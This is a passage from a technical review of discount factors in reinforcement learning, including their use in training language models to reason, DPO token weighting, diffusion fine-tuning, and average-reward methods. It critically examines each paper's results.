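Language models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard problem. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and similar sources. With ordinary PPO and λ = 0.95, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers did not score length, so the cause had to be in the advantage estimates.

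They found two causes. The first was the critic's starting point. Engineers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. It tends to score unfinished text low, and lower the earlier the text breaks off. The predictions therefore rise as the text grows, which makes δ positive at token after token. The sum of these false gains is largest for the earliest tokens, and training on them shortened the answers. The remedy was to train the critic on answers from a fixed policy, with λ = 1, before changing the policy.

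The second cause was that the final reward faded at λ = 0.95. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave the critic λ = 1 and kept a lower λ for the actor, whose updates are more sensitive to noise. The critic can use λ = 1 because the return is one bounded number, not a long sum of noisy rewards as in simulated robot tasks. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved per attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. GRPO is a common alternative to PPO that has no critic and compares several answers to the same question.

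| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic, without separate λ values | 29.4 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ values | 41.9 |

With twice the token limit, the complete method scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.

These numbers don't show how much damage the fading reward did. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues kept the critic at λ = 1 and varied the actor's λ. The scores were 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The last score matches that of the run "without separate λ values", and the two also match on the other AIME measure and a general science test. If that run used λ = 1 for both the actor and the critic, its loss of 12.5 points came from noise in the actor's updates. The rise from 5.6 to 29.4 would then combine the effects of pretraining the critic and raising its λ. A run with a pretrained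 critic and λ = 0.95 for both actor and critic would separate them.

*VAPO* keeps the critic at λ = 1 and makes the actor's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl),

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. The weights 1, λ, λ², … then sum to αl, so the estimate looks further ahead in longer answers. The direct weight of the final reward at the first token is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. This is 37 per cent for α = 1 but less than 0.005 per cent for α = 0.1. The formula therefore treats long and short answers alike, but with a small α the first tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

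The complete system scored 60.4 on AIME, up from 5 with ordinary PPO and about 10 points above the best earlier method without a critic. It combined the new λ rule with at least six other changes, including a pretrained critic and extra training on correct answers, so the total gain doesn't measure the rule's contribution.

Both reports describe estimation error. The objective was undiscounted throughout, although the short answers looked like the work of a myopic learner.

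### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Long answers take more time and computing power, but a reward for accuracy alone does not favor short ones. Ayoub and colleagues therefore discount on purpose. Their true objective is to find the most accurate policy and, among equally accurate policies, the one that uses the fewest tokens. Undiscounted training does not account for length, so a γ slightly below 1 fits this objective better than γ = 1.

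Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct ones. Ayoub and colleagues show that close to γ = 1 the discounted return is approximately

p · (1 − (1−γ)·(L−1)).

Accuracy decides first, because the length term vanishes as γ approaches 1. Between equally accurate policies, the shorter one wins. They prove that every Blackwell optimal policy has both properties, and that a Blackwell threshold below 1 exists if the set of available policies is finite. (A network's possible output probabilities are not a finite set, but the policies that always pick the most probable token are, and those are the ones they evaluate.)

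If γ is below the threshold, discounting favours shorter answers at the expense of accuracy. Suppose one policy answers correctly 90 per cent of the time in 1,000 tokens and another 80 per cent of the time in 200 tokens. The longer answers score higher only if γ^800 is above 0.8/0.9, so γ must be above about 0.99985, an effective horizon of 6,800 tokens. At γ = 0.999, the short answers score 0.66 and the long ones 0.33. If the difference in accuracy were smaller, the threshold would be closer to 1. For a set of questions, Ayoub and colleagues use the highest threshold of any question in it, so a single hard question can determine the γ that is safe for all of them.

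In their experiments, they discounted the reward for correctness, counting only the reasoning tokens, but did not discount the reward for correct formatting. The discounted runs produced shorter answers, so they sampled more of them to keep the total number of training tokens comparable. They report substantially shorter answers on GSM8K, MATH and other sets of math problems, with the same accuracy as undiscounted training.

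An alternative to discounting is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model can then learn to stop early to avoid the penalty. For example, suppose a problem takes 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.0005 per token, and the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, earning a reward of 1 for each success. An attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so giving up at once is better. Under discounting, an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than giving up. The paper also claims that discounting creates no misleading local optima, which is too strong, since a quick guess can still earn a higher discounted reward than careful reasoning. It acknowledges that accuracy may suffer when the necessary reasoning is longer than the effective horizon.

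Discounting also creates no preference for shorter or longer wrong answers when they get a reward of 0, because 0 is worth the same at any time. With the scoring that Yuan and colleagues used, where a wrong answer gets −1, a lower γ would favour *longer* wrong answers, because a later penalty counts for less. Setting γ < 1 therefore favours shorter outputs only when the final reward is positive, although *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes it as an implicit preference for shorter outputs.

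*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each kind of reward its own discount factor γ, with no λ in the formula. A low γ worked best for the repetition penalty because it concentrates the penalty on the repeated tokens, but the correctness reward needed a higher γ. When γ for correctness was too low, performance fell and the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer, as one would expect from horizon error.

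Users may also differ in how much they value brevity. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training one model with several discount factors, each tied to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible". The discounting would then be inherent to the task, because the user has asked for speed.

### Giving early tokens more weight

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers where people or a scoring model preferred one to the other. It needs no critic and no separate reinforcement learning stage. For each token, it computes

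β · ln( π(token) / π_ref(token) ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β controls how closely the first stays to the second. It adds these terms up over each answer and trains the model to give the preferred answer the higher sum.

In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) multiply the DPO term for the token at position t by γ^t. They observed that ordinary DPO changes a model's predictions most at the start of an answer, and that the model is already fairly sure of later tokens. γ = 0.98 usually worked best, which gives a token 13 per cent of the weight of one 100 positions earlier.

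They support the method with a bound on the loss under an undiscounted objective. Let H be the maximum number of tokens, R the largest possible reward per token in absolute value, and D the average difference between the token probabilities of the best policy and the trained one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Writing h for the sum of the weights 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1), the bound is

2·(H − h)·R + 2·h²·D·R.

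As in the bounds for learning from limited data, the horizon term falls as γ rises, while the second term, which here accounts for an imperfect policy, grows. Shao and colleagues conclude that some γ between 0 and 1 must be best, but this doesn't follow just from one term falling while the other grows. For a fixed D, the sum of the two terms is smallest at h = 1/(2D), so γ = 1 is best if D is below 1/(2H), and γ = 0 is best if D is above 1/2.

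The bound is also too weak to explain an improvement. With H = 500 and D = 0.01, it is smallest at h = 50, or γ ≈ 0.98. This happens to agree with the experiments, but the bound at that point only limits the loss to 950R, and no policy could lose more than 1,000R. D is also not fixed, because the trained policy depends on γ. The bound does not include the effect of γ on training, and any benefit would have to come from that effect.

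The measured gains depend heavily on which version of DPO is the baseline. Shao and colleagues trained three models on answers sampled from those models and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They emphasise the gains over DPO with β = 0.1, the value they also used for their own method. Their full results include DPO with β = 0.01, which did better than DPO with β = 0.1. The table gives the win rate of their method at γ = 0.98 minus that of each version of DPO, in percentage points. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

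| Model | AlpacaEval 2, against β = 0.1 | AlpacaEval 2, against β = 0.01 | Arena-Hard, against β = 0.1 | Arena-Hard, against β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | +5.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemma2 9B | +6.3 | +2.7 | +9.7 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | +8.8 | +4.8 | +3.3 | −1.3 |

A lower β may also account for part of the remaining gain. Multiplying a token's term by γ^t has the same effect as using a smaller β for that token. At γ = 0.98, the effective β falls from 0.1 to 0.01 within 114 tokens. Shao and colleagues also count tokens from the start of the prompt, so even the first token of the answer has a reduced weight. When they counted from the start of the answer instead, the method still beat DPO but did clearly worse than when they counted from the prompt. The token weights in the two versions differ only by a constant factor for each prompt, which acts exactly like a change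 in β. Isolating the benefit of favouring early tokens would require tuning β for both DPO and the discounted method.

Their method did not consistently shorten answers. Among the models in the table, it shortened the AlpacaEval answers of Llama3 and Mistral-NeMo by 14 and 11 per cent compared with DPO at β = 0.1, but lengthened those of Gemma2 by 12 per cent. When the training pairs came from other models, lower values of γ generally produced longer answers. Any shortening is a side effect of the weighting, because the method doesn't penalize a good answer for being long.

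### Discounting early denoising steps

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Training can treat each step as an action and reward the finished image. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* that earlier work typically used a discount factor of γ = 1, which gave every step equal credit.

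Kang and colleagues discount early denoising steps because these steps have little influence on the final image, since later steps add their own randomness, and because the training signal is less reliable at early steps. Their method predicts the finished image from a partly denoised one, scores the prediction, and uses the gradient of the score to adjust the model. These predictions are poor when the image is still nearly pure noise. The method therefore multiplies the score by γ^(t−1), where t is the number of steps left. With 50 steps and γ = 0.9, the weight is 1 at the last step and about 0.006 at the first.

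The loss at each step also penalises departures from the original model, with strength α. This penalty isn't discounted, so its weight relative to the score is about 175 times as large at the first step as at the last. A lower γ therefore keeps the early steps close to the original model, which is again a form of regularisation.

Kang and colleagues tested this on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an automatic aesthetic score as the reward. Without discounting, the score rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with γ = 0.9, but the images matched their prompts less well and became more alike. Among γ = 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, higher values likewise led to higher scores but less variety and less fidelity to the prompt.

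The final policy trained with γ = 1 therefore scored higher on the training reward. The lower γ was better only on qualities that the aesthetic score does not measure, so its main benefit was to limit how far the model could exploit an incomplete reward. A larger α, which strengthens the penalty at every step, might do the same. The ablation changed only γ, so it does not show whether protecting the early steps in particular works better than increasing α.

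## Methods that pursue the true objective, and how they performed

A designer who wants high total or average reward can avoid the horizon error of a low γ. Some methods drop discounting. Others choose γ based on the accuracy the designer needs, change the rewards to offset the discounting, or use more than one discount factor. Not all of these methods are proven to find the best policy for the true objective, and some have only scored better in tests.

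### Learning the average reward

Average-reward methods estimate the average reward per step, ḡ, and subtract it from each reward instead of discounting. The sum of these differences estimates the bias (often called the differential value in this literature) from the expansion around γ = 1.

The oldest such algorithm for trial-and-error learning is Schwartz's R-learning from 1993. It keeps a table R(s, a) with one entry for each state and action. Suppose action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′. The algorithm then computes

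δ = r − ḡ + max R(s′, a′) − R(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and adds α·δ to the table entry, where α is a step size. Apart from the subtraction of ḡ, this is Q-learning with γ = 1. If a was the action with the highest estimate, the algorithm also recomputes δ with the new entry and adds η·δ to ḡ, where η is a second step size.

In the printer and mail loops, the correct average reward is 2 per step, so a mail round trip is worth 20 − 10·2 = 0 and a printer round trip is worth 5 − 5·2 = −5. The mail trip is better by 5. This comparison uses no discount factor, but it does depend on the estimated average ḡ, because the difference between the two trips is 15 − 5ḡ. An error in ḡ reverses the choice only if it pushes the estimate above 3, which makes the shorter printer trip look better.

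Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, adapted R-learning to neural networks. They update ḡ after every action, including the random ones that the agent takes to explore, because skipping those steps wastes data. This is sound at the correct solution, where δ averages zero after every action, good or bad. Differential Q-learning (Wan, Naik and colleagues, 2021) also uses δ from every step to update ḡ. Xu, Xie and colleagues compute the update of ḡ from a slowly changing copy of the network, so that the target for ḡ shifts less during training.

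Their task was to decide which of 8 sensors should send fresh readings to 24 users, trading freshness against energy. They compared their method with a deep version of RVI Q-learning, which subtracts the current value of one fixed reference state instead of a separate ḡ. Over 30 runs with different reference states and random seeds, the RVI version's results varied widely with the choice of reference state, probably because in a task of this size that state may never come up in training. Their R-learning version needs no reference state and learned much more steadily. Neither version has a convergence proof for neural networks. RVI Q-learning is still used, for example in a version of SAC by Hisaki and Ono (2024) that *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) mentions.

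### Which states must stay reachable

A single number ḡ can be right only if the best average reward is the same from every state. If a door locks behind the agent and leaves it in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the rest of the building gives 2, no single ḡ is right for both places. An agent that learns in one uninterrupted run also can't go back to learn about the rest of the building.

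Proofs for average-reward algorithms therefore restrict the task. Dewanto and Gallagher set out the usual classes:

| Class of task | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unichain | Under every policy, the agent ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second |
| Weakly communicating | As above, but there may also be states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy |

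Every unichain task and every communicating task is also weakly communicating.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, had to restore the communicating property before they could use average reward. Their true objective is a rule about endless behaviour, such as returning to a charging station again and again. They consider only rules that no finite run of mistakes can permanently break. The agent tracks its progress with an automaton, a machine with finitely many memory states. Combining the automaton with the task can create traps even when the task has none, so they let the agent reset the automaton, for a penalty, without resetting the task. They prove that the combined task is then communicating and that their method converges for finite tasks.

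Kazemi and colleagues tested Differential Q-learning with this construction against two discounted methods, each in a single run without restarts. They drew 200 random settings per method and task and trained each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no setting of the discounted methods produced a policy that followed the rule, while some settings of Differential Q-learning did so on every task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting, because only Differential Q-learning could reset its automaton. When the discounted methods could restart the task periodically, all three methods found optimal policies after tuning by hand, and Differential Q-learning was the fastest on 3 of 10 tasks.

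### Where average reward cannot decide

If a task ends and gives no reward afterwards, every policy has an average reward of 0. Restarting the task immediately after each episode gives the policies different averages, but it changes the objective. A policy that earns 10 points in 10 steps then beats one that earns 15 points in 30 steps, despite its lower score per episode. Maximizing the score per episode therefore requires a method for total reward.

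Policies in continuing tasks can also have the same average reward. For example, two loops with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, … tie on average reward, and only the bias favours the first. Even learning the bias values exactly doesn't fully break the tie. When an agent follows the first loop, going round the second once and then returning has the same bias as staying in the first, so the two actions appear equally good.

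Schneckenreither handles such ties with two discount factors. For each of them, the learner keeps a table X_γ of discounted values with the part due to the average reward, g/(1−γ), removed. The update moves X_γ(s, a) towards

r − ḡ + γ · max X_γ(s′, a′).

The higher factor, γ₁, is at or near 1, and the lower one, γ₀, might be 0.8. The agent keeps every action whose value at γ₁ is within a tolerance ε of the best. Among those, it takes the action with the highest value at γ₀, so the lower factor acts only as a tie-breaker. For the two loops, the values at γ₀ = 0.8 are 0.555 and 0.145, so the agent chooses the loop that gives its reward sooner.

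Schneckenreither calls the method near-Blackwell-optimal. His proofs assume a unichain task, correct values and suitable settings, so they don't show that the learner reaches the correct values. The tie-breaker can also choose wrongly. In one of his examples it does so for every γ₀ below 0.848, and for any fixed γ₀ below 1 there is a task where it fails.

His most demanding test was a queue with one server. Jobs arrive at random, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. The agent receives a reward of 12 for each job it accepts, and jobs in the system incur a holding cost. Admitting up to 2 jobs and admitting up to 3 both give the best possible average reward of 30, but only admitting up to 3 is Blackwell optimal. The table shows the average reward per step after a million learning steps, over 40 repetitions.

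| Discount factor | Schneckenreither's method (γ₁) | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 26.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 29.8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 29.9 | – |

Q-learning scored far lower than the new method, largely because of how it chose between nearly equal estimates and less because of discounting. The new method compared actions with a tolerance of 5, while Q-learning always took the highest estimate. When Schneckenreither gave Q-learning the same kind of tolerance at γ = 0.99, it found the policy that admits 2 jobs, which has the best average reward, but it still missed the Blackwell optimal policy.

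A test on a 5 × 5 grid shows another learning problem. Every move gives a random reward between 0 and 8, less 1 for bumping into the edge. At the goal, the agent can collect 10 and restart from a random square. The best possible average reward is 5.2 per step. Schneckenreither's method achieved 5.19 and the best Q-learning variant 3.44. At γ = 0.99, Q-learning's estimates start at 0 and have to rise to around 520. They rise first for the squares the agent visits most, which leads it to visit those squares even more. After a million steps, Q-learning valued a far corner at nearly 400 and the goal at about 100. This is estimation error, since a perfect learner at γ = 0.99 would head for the goal.

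### Reward centering

*Reward Centering* (Naik et al., 2024) gives a simple remedy for the slow climb while keeping the discount factor. The method subtracts the average reward from every reward and otherwise leaves the discounted algorithm unchanged. For Q-learning, this gives the same update as for one of Schneckenreither's two tables.

In a continuing task, subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers every discounted value by c/(1−γ) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. On the printer and mail loops with γ = 0.99, Q-learning must learn values of 186.5 and 191.1, while Schneckenreither's adjusted values are −13.3 and −8.8. The gap between the loops is about 4.6 in both cases, but his method doesn't have to learn the shared offset of about 200. It settled after 1 million steps, compared with 10.3 million for ordinary Q-learning.

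Centering doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't reduce horizon error. At γ = 0.8, the centered learner still chooses the printer. Centering can help indirectly if it makes a high γ easier to learn with, because the designer can then raise γ above the threshold.

The estimate of the average reward must also be accurate. If it is 1 when the true average is 2, an offset of 100 remains in the values at γ = 0.99. A moving average of observed rewards works when the data come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms reuse data from older policies, whose average reward may differ. For these, Naik and colleagues suggest updating the estimate from the value errors δ, as Differential Q-learning does.

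*Reward Centering* claims that almost every reinforcement learning algorithm should benefit from centering. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* partly supports this. The version of centering based on δ improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested in that study, with an average gain of 10.8 per cent on simulated robots. But *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* reports that two versions of SAC with centering, its own and an earlier one, still got worse on some tasks at large γ.

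Centering is also unsafe in tasks that end, because subtracting a positive average at every step penalizes time and so favours shorter episodes. A related problem arises even in a continuing task when robots fall over and need a reset. The designer must decide how large the reset penalty is and which step it applies to. The same SAC study found that the choice of step can affect performance significantly.

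### Choosing γ from the accuracy needed

The worst-case bounds on the Blackwell threshold are so large because they guarantee an exactly optimal policy. A designer who accepts a small loss of average reward can use a much lower γ. Jin and Sidford (2021) and Zurek and Chen (2024) analysed this reduction from average-reward to discounted problems, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both among recent advances in finite-data guarantees.

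Let g* be the best average reward, which we assume is the same from every state. Let H be the span of the bias, the difference between the highest and lowest bias of any state under a Blackwell optimal policy. H is the most total reward an agent can lose in the long run by starting in a worse state. In the stay-or-walk corridor, H is 100, because an agent at the near end collects nothing for 100 steps while one at the far end collects 1 per step.

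An agent that follows the Blackwell optimal policy has a discounted value of at least g*/(1−γ) − H in every state. The policy that is optimal for γ has at least as high a value everywhere. Averaged over the states that it visits in the long run, its discounted value equals its own average reward g divided by 1−γ. Multiplying by 1−γ gives

g ≥ g* − (1−γ) · H.

An effective horizon of H/ε is therefore enough to keep the loss per step to at most ε. The bound limits the loss without guaranteeing that the policy is optimal, so it holds however close the second-best policy comes to the best. The table shows this for the corridor with different rewards at the near end and a tolerance of ε = 0.1.

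| Reward for staying | Effective horizon at the switching point | Horizon that suffices for ε = 0.1 | Loss per step at that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9,950 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

In the last two rows, the agent follows the wrong policy by staying at the near end, but it loses almost nothing. In the first row, the bound requires far more steps than necessary, though 1,000 is still far fewer than the 6.9 million that the general bound for deterministic tasks requires.

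The argument also holds when there is estimation error. If the learned policy falls short of the discounted optimum by at most e in every state, the guarantee becomes g ≥ g* − (1−γ)(H + e). With an effective horizon of 2H/ε, an error of e = H still keeps g within ε of g*. In the corridor, this allows an error of 100 in values of up to 2,000.

Jin and Sidford state their result in terms of the mixing time, t_mix, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering, whatever the policy. They need a horizon of order t_mix/ε. Zurek and Chen use the span, H, instead. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most a constant times the mixing time, but it can be far smaller. In the corridor, if a policy stays at whichever end it starts from, the starting state always matters, so t_mix is infinite while H is 100. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Jin and Sidford need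 about t_mix/ε³ samples of each action in each state, and Zurek and Chen need about H/ε². Halving the tolerance ε therefore takes about four times as much data with Zurek and Chen's method, compared with eight times for Jin and Sidford's.

These guarantees apply to the true objective, within the tolerance, but the designer has to know H or an upper limit on it. H can also be so large that the tolerance hardly helps. In the coin-flip task from the lower bounds, H is in the billions because an agent with 31 states needs about two billion steps to reach the permanent reward. If the agent can get trapped in places with different averages, g* is no longer a single number, and the argument needs another term for the time before the agent settles in one of them.

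### Changing the reward instead

When the true objective is the total reward of an episode, a program can also optimise it directly. Evolution strategies, for example, try slightly altered policies, compare their total rewards and move towards the better ones. They need no value estimates or discount factor, but every comparison takes complete episodes, so they generally use a lot of data. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, instead keep a low discount factor and learn a substitute reward, so that the policy that maximises the discounted sum of substitute rewards also maximises the total real reward.

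In the smallest example, the agent can go left for rewards of 0.5 and then 0.5, or right for 0 and then 2. Right has the higher total, 2 against 1, but left has the higher discounted value at any γ below 1/3. At γ = 0.2, left is worth 0.6 and right is worth 0.4.

Tessler and Mannor prove that a suitable substitute reward exists for any episode of limited length. One construction divides the reward at step t by γ^t. In the example, the second rewards become 2.5 and 10, and the discounted values become 1 and 2, the same as the original totals. Because this cancels the discounting exactly, it also brings back the drawbacks of training without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the division multiplies a reward at step 1,000, along with its noise, by about 23,000.

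The other construction adds (1−γ) times the best total still obtainable from the next state. Going right in the example then gives a reward of 1.6 immediately and 2 at the next step, again for a discounted value of 2. This brings the distant reward forward, so even a short-sighted agent can find it. But calculating the added term requires solving the original problem, so the proof shows that such a reward exists without giving a practical way to compute it.

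In practice, the program learns the substitute reward from comparisons. It takes two stretches of recorded behaviour, adds up the real rewards in each, and adjusts the substitute so that the better stretch also gets the higher discounted sum. The printed loss formula has the wrong sign, so minimising it would favour the worse stretch. The agent trains on the substitute while the program is still learning it.

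The experiment used TD3, an actor-critic method, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the average undiscounted score over five runs.

| γ | TD3 | TD3 with reward tweaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
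| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

Tweaking helped most when γ was between 0.97 and 0.98, where it recovered much of the performance lost to the low γ. It did not restore good performance at 0.9, and it did not help at γ = 1, where training was unstable. For a designer who can tune γ, the relevant comparison is between the best results, 3,405 with tweaking and 3,190 without. That gain is uncertain, since each result comes from five runs and the standard deviations are 141 and 246, respectively.

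The recorded stretches were at most 100 steps long, to save computing time. The learned reward can therefore extend the agent's view from 10 or 50 steps to about 100, but not to the whole episode. In the stay-or-walk corridor, staying earns 10 points in the first 100 steps and walking earns none, so a reward learned from those steps would favor staying, the mistake it was meant to correct. Tessler and Mannor argue informally that the method finds the best policy if the agent keeps seeing every possible trajectory, a condition that no large task meets. They also note that the method needs considerably more computing time than ordinary TD3.

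### Several discount factors, or a rising one

A network can predict values for many discount factors at once. Fedus and colleagues (2019) combined such predictions to produce other kinds of discounting. For a fixed policy, averaging the values over all γ between 0 and 1 weights a reward t steps ahead by exactly 1/(t+1), a form of hyperbolic discounting. But if each prediction assumes the best policy for its own γ, the average mixes the values of different policies, and choosing actions by it may not give the best policy for the combined weighting. Fedus and colleagues also reported better scores on many Atari games when the network learned several horizons as a side task. This suggests that the extra predictions help the network learn useful features, which can happen whether or not the agent's own γ suits the true objective.

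Romoff and colleagues (2019) split one long-horizon value into parts, in *Separating value functions across time-scales*. With discount factors γ₀ < γ₁ < γ₂, the learner estimates the value at γ₀ and then only the differences between neighbouring values. The difference W between the values at γ₀ and γ₁ satisfies

W(s) = E[ (γ₁ − γ₀) · V_γ₀(s′) + γ₁ · W(s′) ].

The immediate reward cancels in the differences between values at successive discount factors, so it enters only the estimate with the shortest horizon. For a constant reward of 1 and factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the parts are 10, 90 and 900, which sum to the full value of 1,000. The designer can choose a different step size for each part, so the short-term part can settle quickly while the long-term ones average over more data. If the estimates are exact, their sum equals the value at the highest discount factor. The method can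 therefore make that value easier to learn, but any horizon error at the highest factor remains.

A schedule changes γ during training. François-Lavet and colleagues (2015) proposed starting with a low γ and reducing 1−γ by 2 per cent after each training period, so that going from γ = 0.95 to 0.99 takes 80 periods. This agrees with the finding that the best γ rises with the amount of data. If the final γ is above the Blackwell threshold and the learner converges at that value, it ends with the right policy regardless of the earlier values. Those values can still matter in practice, because an agent that learns at a low γ to stay at the near end of the corridor collects little data about the far end. The later rise in γ may then come too late unless the agent keeps exploring.

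### A discount factor for each state

In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) let the discount factor depend on the state. A small network outputs γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999, and the critic's target becomes r + γ(s) · V(s′). The researchers reason that value estimates are more reliable in some states than in others, so the agent should look further ahead where its estimates are reliable.

Training this network is difficult because γ(s) is part of the target it learns from. If the network is trained only to minimise the critic's squared error, it can do so by lowering γ(s), which makes the target depend less on uncertain future values. In a test on a navigation task, the discount factor ended up near 0.911 in almost every state for this reason. Wang, Pan and colleagues therefore train γ(s) so that the one-step target matches a five-step return computed with a separate reference discount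 factor. The network can't change that return by lowering γ(s). With this method, the discount factor averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states.

The variation in γ(s) across states seems to compensate for errors in the critic, and it needn't indicate how much the distant future matters in each state. If the critic were exact for the reference discount factor, the five-step return would on average equal the one-step target with that factor, so the best γ(s) would be the reference in every state. In the main experiments, the reference gradually follows the average of γ(s), so nothing keeps it near the true objective's discount factor.

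Wang, Pan and colleagues prove that the updates converge for a finite table of values if γ(s) stays fixed. The resulting policy is the best one for an objective with those discount factors (and SAC's bonus for randomness), but it may not be the best for total reward. For instance, when rewards are positive, a longer route through states with a high γ(s) can look better than a short one. They state that the theory doesn't cover neural networks or the joint training of γ(s) and the critic.

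AdaGamma improved test scores over a fixed γ of 0.99. With SAC, the total reward rose from 5,371 to 6,908 on Humanoid and from 3,101 to 4,130 on Ant, both simulated robots. The Ant result varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 1,155. Fixing γ at the average value AdaGamma had learned gave lower scores than AdaGamma in every case, and a wider search over fixed values didn't close the gap either. The gain therefore did not come merely from a better constant γ.

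A four-week trial also tested AdaGamma outside simulation, on a system that recommends coupons to customers of the Chinese company JD Logistics. About a million users took part, half with AdaGamma and half with ordinary SAC. The AdaGamma group had a consistently larger increase in orders per user, while the share of sales spent on coupons differed by less than 0.1 per cent. The company cares about orders per user, and measuring it doesn't require a discount factor. But the trial compared complete systems, so it can't show whether the gain came from pursuing longer-term orders or from more accurate value estimates.
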